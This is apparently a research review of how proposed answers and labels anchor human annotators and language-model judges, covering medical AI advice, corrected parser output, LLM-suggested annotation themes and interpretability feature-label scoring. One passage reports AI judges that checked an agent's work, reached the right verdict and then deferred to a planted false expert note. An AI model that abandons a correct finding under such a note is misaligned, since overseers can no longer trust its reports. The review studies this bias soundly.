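Suppose someone has to predict whether a student will pass a course and has no view beforehand. The AI predicts a pass, and it is right 85% of the time, which gives odds of about 5.7 to 1 in favour of a pass. If the student's record suggests a fail by 4 to 1, an unbiased person should still follow the AI. If the record suggests a fail by 10 to 1, they should reject the AI's prediction. Someone with a β of 2 would treat the prediction as odds of about 32 to 1 and follow it in both cases. We can therefore recognise anchoring only if we know how strong the other evidence is.

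Rastogi and colleagues used this task in two experiments with online workers. They told everyone that the AI was 85% accurate, but only 58% of its predictions in the first experiment's test were correct. In eight of the 36 test cases, they deliberately reversed a correct prediction. The 47 participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds.

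More time did not help by itself in the second experiment, which had 479 participants. The relevant cases here are those in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence:

| Condition | Time for these cases | Accuracy on these cases |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
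| AI, more time, and participants told its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

A wrong AI prediction lowered participants' accuracy by about 24 percentage points, even when they had as much time as those without AI. Telling them that the AI was unsure reduced this drop by about a quarter. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group because the AI helped on other cases. The mixed results for time agree with the doubts about time pressure in the experiments on numerical anchoring.

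Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, asks whether these experiments show anchoring. Participants who believed the 85% figure had good reason to follow the AI, and their mistakes could come from the false figure. Everyone received the same figure, so the experiments can't show how much it mattered. Researchers would have to give different groups different figures for the same predictions to find out.

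### Explanations that match what people already believe

People may also accept an explanation because it agrees with what they already believed, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people to judge whether conclusions followed logically from two statements. For example, "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive" together imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people don't believe. They don't imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although this is true.

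| Share of conclusions that people accepted | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 71% | 10% |

Believability mattered most when the reasoning was bad. If the same is true of feature labels, belief bias will help a plausible label most when the label is wrong.

In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) examined a problem with a common way of testing explanations, in which people see which words mattered most to a language model and try to predict its answer. A good model usually gives the right answer, so people can do well by answering the question themselves and ignoring the explanation. González and colleagues added weaker models and inputs designed to mislead models, so that the models' answers would differ more often from what people expected. These controls changed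 which explanation methods performed best.

Feature raters face a similar temptation to accept a label that describes the texts correctly but not the feature. If a feature is active on snippets about lawsuits, "legal disputes" sounds right because a person would describe the texts that way. But the feature might be responding to past-tense verbs, which happen to be common in those snippets.

Cinà, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2023) propose a way to deal with such readings in *Semantic match*. The paper covers attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's answer. Suppose a heatmap on a chest X-ray highlights an area with a cloudy patch. The heatmap shows only where the model's evidence is, so the doctor has to infer what the model responded to there. The doctor may conclude that the model has recognised the patch, but it could be responding to the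 edge of the heart in the same area.

They propose stating that meaning as a hypothesis and testing it. Here, the hypothesis would be that the model relies on cloudy patches. The researcher would check many X-rays to see whether the highlighting appears wherever there is a cloudy patch and disappears when there is none. In a follow-up paper, *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, Cinà and colleagues tried the approach on images and tables of data. It helped them recognise both models that used relevant objects and models that relied on misleading correlations.

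A feature label is a hypothesis, but it is often too loose to test. "Legal disputes" becomes testable once someone decides, before reading any snippets, that a match must mention a court, a lawyer or a legal claim. Anna could then read the label first and still reject the snippet about the hedge. The rule might be too strict, as the search for the literal word "missing" was in the DECODE study, but it would be equally strict for every rater, and other people could see and correct it.

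### Why a label is different from advice

In most of these studies, people answer a question about the world with advice from an AI. A doctor who knows that an AI is usually right should give its answer some weight. In feature rating, people are testing the proposed label itself. If they give a label credit because a good model wrote it, their ratings are no longer an independent check on that model. In the formula above, the ideal β is 1 for a doctor but 0 for a feature rater, so a degree of trust that would be sensible in medicine counts as inflation here.

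A label can legitimately help raters notice a pattern in the evidence that they would have missed, but they should not count the label itself as evidence.

The medical studies also suggest that label-after ratings may be too low. Doctors who had recorded an answer often stuck to it, even when the advice was better. A feature rater's task is slightly different, because after writing a description they rate somebody else's label, but they may mark that label down for differing from their own. In the invented example, Anna's average was 3.6 and Ben's was 3.1. If an unbiased rater would have given 3.3, Anna was too generous by 0.3 and Ben was too strict by 0.2. Treating the whole 0.5-point gap as inflation would then overstate the inflation by 0.2.

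Feature raters also differ from the veterinary radiologists in expertise, which probably makes them easier to influence. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and judged findings they knew from their daily work, while even experienced interpretability researchers see most features for the first time when they rate them. Early advice had a clear effect on the radiologists' judgments of disputed findings and almost none on straightforward ones. Feature raters are closer to a radiologist judging a disputed finding, because they have less knowledge of their own to set against a suggestion.

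Medical researchers can compare each decision with a reference answer, although that answer may itself be uncertain. The radiologists who supplied the reference answers for the dog X-rays agreed with one another only weakly (kappa 0.44). Researchers can measure exactly when a network feature is active, but there is often no agreed answer to whether a label such as "legal disputes" describes it well enough.

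## Does checking a proposed annotation differ from annotating from scratch?

People who build language datasets often have a program annotate the text first and then correct its output. They use the corrected annotations to score programs, sometimes including the one that produced the original annotations. This is the closest measured parallel to fit ratings, because a person reviews a machine's proposal and researchers use the person's verdict to judge the machine. In most experiments, the reviewers' annotations were closer to the machine's than annotations made from scratch were, but they were not always worse.

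### Three reference sets for the same sentences

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied grammatical annotation, in which an annotator gives each word's part of speech, the word it depends on (its head) and the relation between the two. In "Anna read the label", "label" depends on "read" and is its object. A parser is a program that does this automatically. Its labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which both the head and the relation match a reference set.

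The annotators were five students with two months of training and five months of practice. They worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, and four of them took randomly assigned roles for each sentence:

- One annotated the sentence from scratch, and a second corrected that annotation. This produced the human-based set.
- A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo.
- A fourth corrected the output of a parser called RBG.

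Reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had written the annotations they were checking. They had to delete a marker beside each word to approve its annotation, so they could not accept a proposal by doing nothing. The researchers then scored both parsers against all three sets.

| Labelled attachment score | Human-based set | Corrected Turbo output | Corrected RBG output |
|---|---|---|---|
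| Turbo | 82.29 | 89.16 | 84.42 |
| RBG | 82.05 | 84.86 | 87.87 |

The parsers are nearly tied on the human-based set. Turbo leads by 4.3 points on the corrected Turbo output, and RBG leads by 3.5 on the corrected RBG output. A researcher with only one of the corrected sets would have concluded that the parser that supplied its draft was clearly better.

Reviewers who corrected RBG's output did not see Turbo's output for the same sentence, so they could not have copied it. Turbo still scores 2.13 points higher on their set than on the human-based one. This gain comes from answers that the two parsers have in common. Turbo gains another 4.74 points when reviewers see its own output, and this part is a bias towards Turbo in particular. The total gain for each parser is therefore

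gain = shared part + part specific to the parser

Turbo: 6.87 = 2.13 + 4.74

RBG: 5.82 = 2.81 + 3.01

The shared part makes both parsers look better, while the specific part also distorts the comparison between them. If researchers built a reference set of feature labels by correcting one language model's labels, that model would probably gain a similar advantage over other models.

The reviewers may have kept a parser's answer because it was right and the human annotator was wrong, so a higher score does not prove that they made mistakes. The human-based set also has an anchor, since its reviewers started from another person's annotation and left about 95% of it unchanged.

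### What blind judges preferred

To compare quality, Berzak and colleagues had the fifth annotator rank the competing answers wherever the sets differed, without knowing the source of each. Judges preferred the human-based answer to the corrected Turbo output in 64% of disagreements about heads and 62% of those about relations. Against the corrected RBG output, the figures were 61% and 58%. Equally good sets would have given about 50% in each case.

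The judges' preference was much stronger when the reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave:

| Share of cases in which judges preferred the human-based answer | Part of speech | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved an answer only Turbo gave | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| Reviewer approved an answer only RBG gave | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Reviewer approved an answer both parsers gave | 52% | 58% | 52% |

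Most of these approvals were mistakes, so the specific bias looks like real inflation. Answers that both parsers gave were about as good as the human ones, except for a small but statistically significant disadvantage for heads. These shared answers were also more common. For heads, reviewers approved 424 that differed from the human-based set, compared with 231 that only one parser gave. The judges came from the same group as the annotators, so they may have favoured answers that reflected their shared training.

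Berzak and colleagues suggest that annotators could review the answers on which several parsers agree and do the rest from scratch.

### When several language models propose the same label

DECODE uses a similar idea when it marks phrases that several language models proposed with darker clusters. If feature labels behaved like parser output, raters should be most suspicious of phrases that only one model proposed. But agreement between language models may be weaker evidence than agreement between these parsers.

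Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

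Suppose two models each answer 70% of such questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 49% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on 3%, so an answer they agreed on would be right 94% of the time. Now suppose they are both wrong on 20% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They are then both right on 60% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on 12%, so an agreed answer is right 83% of the time. That is still better than one model's 70%, but an agreed answer is almost three times as likely to be wrong as it would be if the errors were independent.

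Another problem with feature labels is that three models that see only activating examples could all write "fruit" for the citrus feature in the earlier example, and a rater would see a dark cluster.

### A study that found no loss of quality

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about corrected parser output. Four annotators worked on Czech newspaper text, either from scratch or by correcting a parser. Everyone did both, and nobody annotated the same text twice. Without any other aids, the results were as follows:

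| | From scratch | Correcting the parser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct heads | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Correct heads and relations | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Agreement on relations (kappa) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Total time for the four annotators | 801 minutes | 471 minutes |

The accuracy figures have margins of error of about half a point, so there is no sign that correcting the parser's output and annotating from scratch differ in accuracy. Annotators who corrected the parser were faster and agreed with one another more.

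Parser accuracy is one of several differences that could explain why Berzak and colleagues found a loss of quality and Mikulová and colleagues did not. A more accurate parser leaves reviewers fewer mistakes to overlook. The Czech parser was more accurate, with a labelled attachment score of about 91 on similar text before some of the annotation rules changed. The English parsers scored about 82 on learners' essays, which contain grammatical errors.

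The studies also differed in their from-scratch annotation. In the English study, a second person had already corrected it, which removed many careless slips. The Czech study compared one person working alone with a parser and a person together.

The Czech reference set may also have favoured the parser slightly. The guideline writers built it by settling disagreements between four versions of each text, two of which had started from the parser's output. A mistake that appeared in all four versions would not have shown up as a disagreement.

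But both findings could be true even without these differences, because equally accurate annotations can contain different mistakes. For example, suppose a parser annotates 90 of 100 words correctly. Two people working from scratch each make five mistakes, all on words the parser got right, and never on the same word as each other. When the same two people correct the parser's output, they both fix the same five obvious mistakes, miss the other five and add none of their own.

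| | From scratch | Correcting the parser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each person | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement between them | 90% | 100% |
| Parser's score against either person | 85% | 95% |

Annotators are no less accurate when they correct the parser's output than when they annotate from scratch, but correcting raises the parser's measured score from 85% to 95%. The parser is actually right 90% of the time, so five of those ten points overstate its accuracy, and the other five make up for annotators' slips that had been wrongly counted as parser errors.

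Evidence is mixed on whether people make different kinds of mistakes when they review a proposed annotation than when they annotate from scratch. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites Fort and Sagot (2010) for the finding that errors are more systematic when people correct a program's output and more random when they work alone. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Rehbein and colleagues (2009) on annotating word meanings, in which automatic suggestions improved quality and annotators made the same kinds of mistakes with and without them.

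### Suggested themes and topics

Deciding what a text is about, like rating features, leaves more room for interpretation than annotating grammar, which has detailed rules. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested suggestions on this kind of task in a preregistered experiment with 410 online annotators. The main part used 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people annotated each quote with any of 20 themes that applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some annotators saw no suggestions, and others saw themes proposed by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers then scored each model against the themes that at least three of the five people had chosen.

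| | No suggestions | With the model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's F1 score | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Share of GPT-4's themes that at least three people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share of GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover three ways of showing GPT-4's suggestions: as a list of tags, as a list that named AI as the source, and as answers already highlighted on the form. Naming AI as the source evidently did little to reduce the suggestions' influence. Suggestions did not save time, but people who saw them felt more confident.

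The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the conversations. Without them, people applied "basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest personal reason for deciding about vaccination. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list, they applied it to 19, and it tied for second most common. GPT-4's score did not rise for "discussion of post-pandemic future", the theme on which it had originally matched people best. This fits the earlier evidence that suggestions matter less when people would have reached the same answer without them.

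The two models matched each other better (F1 of 0.62) than either matched people who had seen no suggestions. Their labels may therefore reflect a shared interpretation of the themes that differs from most people's, much as the two parsers shared answers. Schroeder and colleagues had no judges to decide which interpretation was better, so the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 measures how far people moved towards GPT-4, not how much of that movement was a mistake.

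Proposed labels also sway experts. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each annotated one interview unaided and another while seeing GPT-4's topics. Average agreement with GPT-4 rose from a kappa of 0.44 to 0.72, and the experts worked more than twice as fast. The increase in kappa ranged from 0.03 for one expert to 0.55 for another, though some of this variation must come from differences between the interviews.

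In an earlier stage of the same study, which is closer to writing feature labels, the experts drew up a list of topics from another set of interviews. The two who worked without GPT-4 found 14 and 21 topics, which they combined into a list of 27. The two who started from GPT-4's 22 topics found 14 and 12, and their combined list had 12. They mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's suggestions and seldom added their own. When all four later agreed on a final list of 20, five of the topics were missing from GPT-4's list, including "policing and surveillance". A person who edits a machine's feature label may similarly adjust its wording without looking for a different pattern.

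Suggestions do not always narrow people's choices. When Belcavello and colleagues had five annotators correct a program's labels for the scenes that words evoke, such as buying or motion, the annotators used a wider variety of labels than when they worked from scratch. Both conditions covered the same sentences, but nobody corrected a sentence they had already annotated from scratch. Moving towards a suggestion can also correct a mistake. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators looked for clues about who had written a text and saw a model's answers only after recording their own. A later expert review found that the model had identified some clues the annotators had missed, such as an Italian complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

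### Agreement that comes from the suggestion

Researchers often use agreement between raters to judge quality, which works only if the raters reach their answers independently, as the invented example of 100 words shows. In an early experiment for the Penn Treebank, a large collection of annotated English text, annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech tags when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's tags. Beck and colleagues warn that such figures can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestions.

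*Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger rise. Three people chose the main propaganda technique in each tweet. A language model then marked suspicious passages and named a technique for each.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All three chose the same technique | 7.6% | 47.9% |
| Krippendorff's alpha (agreement beyond chance) | 0.12 | 0.59 |
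| Average time per tweet | 152 seconds | 41 seconds |

Sahitaj and colleagues interpret this as better reliability. They hid the model's overall answer for each tweet to make people's choices more independent, but the model's passage labels revealed much of that answer. In tweets with at least three marked passages, the first passage's label matched the hidden answer 77% of the time. The majority choice agreed with the hidden answer with a kappa of 0.84. The study had no independent check of accuracy, and the two rounds used different tweets and partly different people, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from better judgment.

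Annotators can agree closely and still often be wrong. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026), two AI annotators had agreement scores above 0.85 on every dataset, but their average accuracy was 0.60.

Two smaller comparisons found little effect on agreement:

- In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels and agreed with each other 70% to 80% of the time. Their agreement was only slightly lower when they worked without the model's labels. The first round covered just 40 texts, so a moderate effect would have been easy to miss.
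- In *SciPaths* (2026), annotators identified which earlier contributions had made a scientific discovery possible. Some drafted an answer and then consulted a language model, and they agreed with others about as much as unassisted people did. They also used different models, so they had no single suggestion to converge on.

### Which wrong proposals people catch

Beck and colleagues planted errors to see which ones people would notice. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that had supposedly come from an AI. On each screen, workers saw a table from a company report with a proposed value and had to say whether the value was correct.

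| Type of error | Share of errors that people caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | 77% |
| Value that broke one of the task's rules | 31% |

Everyone saw a proposed value, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made without one. The rules were probably difficult anyway. On one table, where the proposal was correct but recognising this took specialist knowledge, only 21% of people got it right.

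Feature raters may likewise notice when a label matches none of the examples but accept one that is subtly too broad. If so, a control that uses only unrelated labels as the wrong ones would make raters look more careful than they are.

The experiment also required half of the workers to enter the correct value whenever they marked a proposal as wrong. These workers rejected fewer proposals, both correct and incorrect. If feature raters have to write a better label each time they give a low score, they may give fewer low scores to avoid the extra work.

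## Do language-model judges lean towards the label too?

Language models now make most ratings of how well a label fits a network feature. Their prompts usually put the label before the examples, and in experiments on similar tasks the models often lean towards whatever verdict or category the prompt already contains. Nobody knows how much this inflates the ratings, since no published study seems to have compared scores with the label placed before and after the examples.

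### The label comes first in the prompt

*SAEVerbalizer* uses Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model, to select reliable labels from Neuronpedia for training a model that describes features. Each prompt gives the judge the proposed label, then up to 12 activating examples. For each example, the judge answers 1 if the label covers the most active token and 0 if not. It then scores the consistency of the examples and the specificity of the label, each from 1 to 5. A label passes the first round if it covers at least 75% of the examples and both scores are at least 3. A second round applies stricter limits.

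Several instructions in the prompt discourage generous reading. For example, the judge must answer 0 if a label is so broad that it would match almost any word. The judge must also ignore the label when scoring consistency, but it has already read the label by then. The prompt introduces the label as the "reference explanation", a phrase that usually means the correct answer.

The order of the label and examples could affect a model even more directly than a person. Most language models process text from left to right, so later words can't change how the model processed earlier ones. A label at the top can therefore affect how the model processes every example. If the label comes last, the model processes the examples without it, but can still draw on them selectively when it answers.

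A small bias would matter here because most of the candidates were poor. The researchers inspected 200 random features themselves and found that only 23 had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. If a judge accepted 90% of those 23 and 10% of the other 177, nearly half of the labels it accepted would be bad. The real filter probably did better, since people who manually checked 50 accepted labels found them generally consistent with their examples, though they could see the labels too.

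Other prompts also put the label first. In *DLM-Scope* (2026) and *SAEBench* (2025), the judge reads an explanation and then predicts which texts activate the feature. These predictions can be checked against the feature's real activity, so a generous reading of the explanation doesn't automatically raise the score. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), the judge sees the activating text first, then two competing descriptions. The researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the descriptions, and counted a win only if both runs agreed. This removes the advantage of being listed first, but the activating text always came before both descriptions.

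### True, flipped and placebo labels

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether irrelevant labels naming a text's supposed source change a model's judgment. These labels are called tags here to distinguish them from feature labels. Five small open-weight models compared pairs of summaries and could choose either one or a tie. In the main experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, so neither should have been much better. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

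The judges saw each pair under several conditions:

- **Blind:** no tags.
- **True:** summary 1 had the tag "LLM" (large language model) and summary 2 had "TradML", for a traditional summarising program.
- **Flipped:** the tags were supposed to be the wrong way round.
- **Placebo:** the tags looked credible but carried no information.

When the judges gave a direct verdict, they never chose a tie. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge chose summary 1.

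| Judge | Blind | True | Flipped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Following a true tag need not be a bias. In a separate comparison, the judges preferred summaries by a language model to those by traditional programs at least 97% of the time, so a judge that can't separate two summaries could reasonably use the source as a clue. A correct feature label can likewise give a model legitimate help, as it can a person. (In this experiment even the "true" tags were half false, since no traditional program had written summary 2.)

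False and empty tags are more informative because a judge has no good reason to follow them. The placebo tags moved between 210 and 450 verdicts per 1,000, depending on the model. Four judges moved towards summary 1 and Qwen towards summary 2, but a large movement in either direction is a mistake. For features, the equivalent of a flipped tag is a wrong-label control, and a placebo might be a statement such as "this feature has a clear meaning", without specifying what it is.

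The flipped results are hard to interpret because the tags favour summary 2 in the paper's formula but summary 1 in a table caption. If the tags really were swapped, the judges mostly chose the summary with the less flattering tag, so the meaning of the tags can't explain their preference.

Tapwal and colleagues summarise the effect of tags as follows:

label anchoring = shift to the favoured summary / (shift to the favoured summary + shift to the other + shift to ties)

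Each shift is the increase in that answer's share over the blind condition, with decreases counted as zero. Under true tags, all five judges scored 1.00 when they gave direct verdicts, because every shift was towards summary 1. The score measures the direction of the shifts but not their size. For example, Qwen scored about 0.77 under another procedure, where 10 verdicts per 1,000 moved towards the favoured summary and 3 moved towards the other.

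That procedure, "proof before preference", was one of two alternatives to a direct verdict. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations as evidence. It can't change the notes afterwards and has to base its scores on them. In the other alternative, the judge considers the same four criteria but doesn't have to commit to its evidence first. The table again gives choices of summary 1 per 1,000.

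| Judge | Criteria only: blind | True | Placebo | Proof first: blind | True | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 | 680 | 540 | 34 | 39 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 110 | 660 | 620 | 37 | 42 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B | 206 | 920 | 880 | 93 | 90 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 | 867 | 127 | 58 | 68 | 62 |
| Zephyr-7B | 142 | 805 | 718 | 50 | 51 | 54 |

Listing criteria made the judges choose more ties when there were no tags, but it didn't stop the tags from swaying them. Even Qwen shifted a lot despite its low placebo figure, with its choices of summary 2 rising from 104 to 770. Proof before preference almost removed the effect, even though the tags were visible throughout. However, judges using it called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties under every condition. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, so the results don't show whether the procedure also works when one candidate is better.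 The study reports no margins of error.

### Earlier scores and wrong categories

A wrong category resembles a wrong feature label more than a source tag does. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) used messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. GPT-4.1 judged 219 of them both with and without a wrong category from a supposed earlier review. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 68% when it saw the wrong category. Of the 167 messages it judged correctly without the wrong category, it switched 17 (10%) to that category when shown it.

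For another 222 messages, the wrong category was a real mistake by an earlier classifier. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these mistakes when it couldn't see the classifier's answer and 11% when it could. The prompt that showed the answer also said that this was a repeat attempt, which may explain part of the difference.

In their main experiment, eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. The researchers sometimes added a random earlier score, always below the pass mark of 4. This lowered the average by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and between 0.07 and 0.27 for four other models. It had almost no effect on two Llama models. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one story, an earlier score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9, so the model may have reacted to the story's earlier rejection rather than the specific score.

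Warnings had mixed results. When GPT-4.1 was told to disregard the earlier review, the share of correct categories that changed to the wrong one fell from 10% to 4%. In a test with numerical scores, the same kind of warning did not reduce the effect, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it. The instruction in *SAEVerbalizer* to ignore the label when scoring consistency may therefore work, but researchers would have to test it with that judge and task.

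More evidence doesn't always help either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that could run code and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers added a false note that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the judge and the type of task. In between 67% and 75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert.

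A note claiming that a particular error was present had much more effect than a note asking the judge to check for it. If this carries over to features, "this feature is active on legal disputes" should sway a judge more than "check whether these examples concern legal disputes". In four of the five sets of tasks, the false notes were also more effective at making judges reject good work than accept bad work. A proposed label pushes judges towards acceptance, so it may have a weaker effect than the highest figures suggest.

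### Would moving the label help?

Brown and colleagues also varied where the note appeared. It had the most effect in the opening instructions or in a message at the end, and about half as much in the middle of the record of the agent's work. Putting a feature label after the examples in a single prompt might therefore change little, because the end is influential too. To ensure the label can't affect the judge's reading, researchers would need to get the judge's own description before adding the label.

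Other parts of the prompt have order effects too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when judges scored several criteria at once, a criterion's position affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. In the first round of *SAEVerbalizer*, the judge decides whether the label covers each example before it scores consistency, so its answers about the label could affect the consistency score, which is not supposed to depend on the label. In the second round, the judge scores consistency first.

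*DERELAB* (2026) examined how models revise their beliefs when new evidence contradicts them, and found confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task. In one of the two exceptions, the order of the questions had hidden the bias. Extended reasoning nearly removed the bias on one task for one model, whereas step-by-step reasoning did poorly in the scoring experiment.

Studies of feature scoring have varied many parts of the procedure, but not the order in which the label and examples appear. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the texts, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the label and the label's wording. Together, these choices affected automated scores more than the type of SAE did.

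Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, came closer to testing label bias by giving judges the labels of other features. The judges predicted how active a feature would be on each token, and the score was the correlation between their predictions and its real activity. With the right labels, the average correlation was 0.33 for one judge and 0.19 for another. With shuffled labels, it fell to 0.01 and 0.02, so the judges clearly used the labels. But this task has a measurable right answer, and a judge that fails to predict activity from a wrong label might still accept that label if asked whether it fits the examples.

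### What is different about a model judge

Unlike a person, a model can rate a feature again without remembering the label it saw, if each request begins a new conversation. Researchers could have the same model make four ratings per feature, showing it either the right label or a wrong one, before or after the examples. For 1,000 features, this would take 4,000 requests. Kapetanovic and colleagues attempted 192,000 evaluations in their main experiment, but they based their margins of error on the 20 texts because repeating a request reveals little about how the judge would treat a different text. An experiment on features would likewise need many features more than many repeats.

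Keeping everything in one conversation may be risky, because recording a first answer may restrain a model less than it restrains a person. In another condition of *Faithful or Fabricated?*, judges gave a verdict with flipped tags and then learned the true ones. They changed 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts, but only 5% to 22% of those given under proof before preference. The veterinary radiologists described earlier revised about 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with an AI. The comparison is loose, since the judges had reason to reconsider after seeing false tags.

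A model judge may also tend to describe features the way the label-writer does. Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash to both write and score labels. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o describes a feature and scores its interpretability in the same answer, so it is scoring its own reading of the examples. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen and Mistral test each other's labels, so neither scores its own. But models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

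Changing whether a judge sees the label first or last would not reveal a habit it shares with the model that wrote the label. If both models would label the citrus feature "fruit", each will approve the other's label in either position. The order effect is then zero, even though the label is too broad.

### When people and models agree

Researchers often defend a model judge by showing that it agrees with people. *ScopeSAE* checks GPT-4o's annotations against human ones, and *SAEBench* relies on the correlation with human judgments reported by Paulo and colleagues. The raters in that earlier study saw each label with the text. Such agreement can rule out a judge that answers at random, but not a bias that the judge and the people share.

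Suppose a person and a model each rate 100 labels. Sixty fit, 25 are plainly wrong, and 15 are wrong but sound plausible. If both read the label first and accept the 15 plausible ones, they agree on all 100 and kappa is 1, although both are wrong about 15. Suppose instead that the person describes the examples before seeing each label and correctly rejects those 15. The person's accuracy rises from 85% to 100%, but agreement with the model falls to 85% and kappa to 0.67. Someone who chose between the two procedures by agreement would have the person read the label first, even though that is less accurate.

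The source tags made Gemma, Mistral and Zephyr agree about summaries that people could hardly tell apart. With true tags, all three models chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs. Without tags, each chose it about half the time, so any two of them would have agreed on only about half the pairs if their choices were independent.

Schroeder and colleagues warn that the same thing can happen when people review a model's output, as the two researchers in *From Input to Output* did. Agreement between the people and the model would be better evidence if the people had judged the examples without seeing the label, or if both had also rejected plausible but wrong labels.

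## Which rating tasks avoid the bias, and what do they give up?

Researchers can limit a proposed label's influence by leaving the label out, hiding which inputs activate the feature, asking a question with a right answer, or holding the label back until the rater has written a description. Leaving the label out removes its influence completely but can't test whether the label is right. The other three methods test the label, but each leaves some room for bias.

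| Task | What the rater sees | What the rater does | Tests the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection | Four activating texts and one intruder | Picks the intruder | No |
| Two-choice image task | Images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then two new ones | Picks the new image that activates it more | No |
| Concept annotation | The label and a set of inputs, with activation hidden | Marks the inputs that match the label | Yes |
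| Detection | The label and a set of texts | Predicts which texts activate the feature | Yes |
| Fuzzing | The label and texts with marked words | Decides whether the marked words are the active ones | Yes |
| Label-after rating | Activating examples, then the label | Writes a description, then rates the label | Yes |

### Finding the intruder

Most automated scores start from a written label, so a low score can mean either a bad feature or a bad label. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, do without the label. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell activating texts from other texts, even if the person can't put the pattern into words. Their task works as follows:

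1. A program ranks the feature's activating texts by strength, divides them into tenths and picks four texts from one tenth.
2. It adds an intruder, a text that activates other features but not this one.
3. It marks the active words in the four texts and a similar number of random words in the intruder.
4. The rater picks the intruder.

The human raters were the researchers themselves. On 105 features from a small language model, they found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. On the most strongly activating texts, they found it 78% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

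The raters were researchers testing their own method, which would be a serious weakness in a study of fit ratings because they could be generous without noticing. It matters less here because wanting a feature to make sense doesn't help anyone find the intruder. They could still remember a feature from an earlier trial, so the program mixed the features to avoid long runs of the same one.

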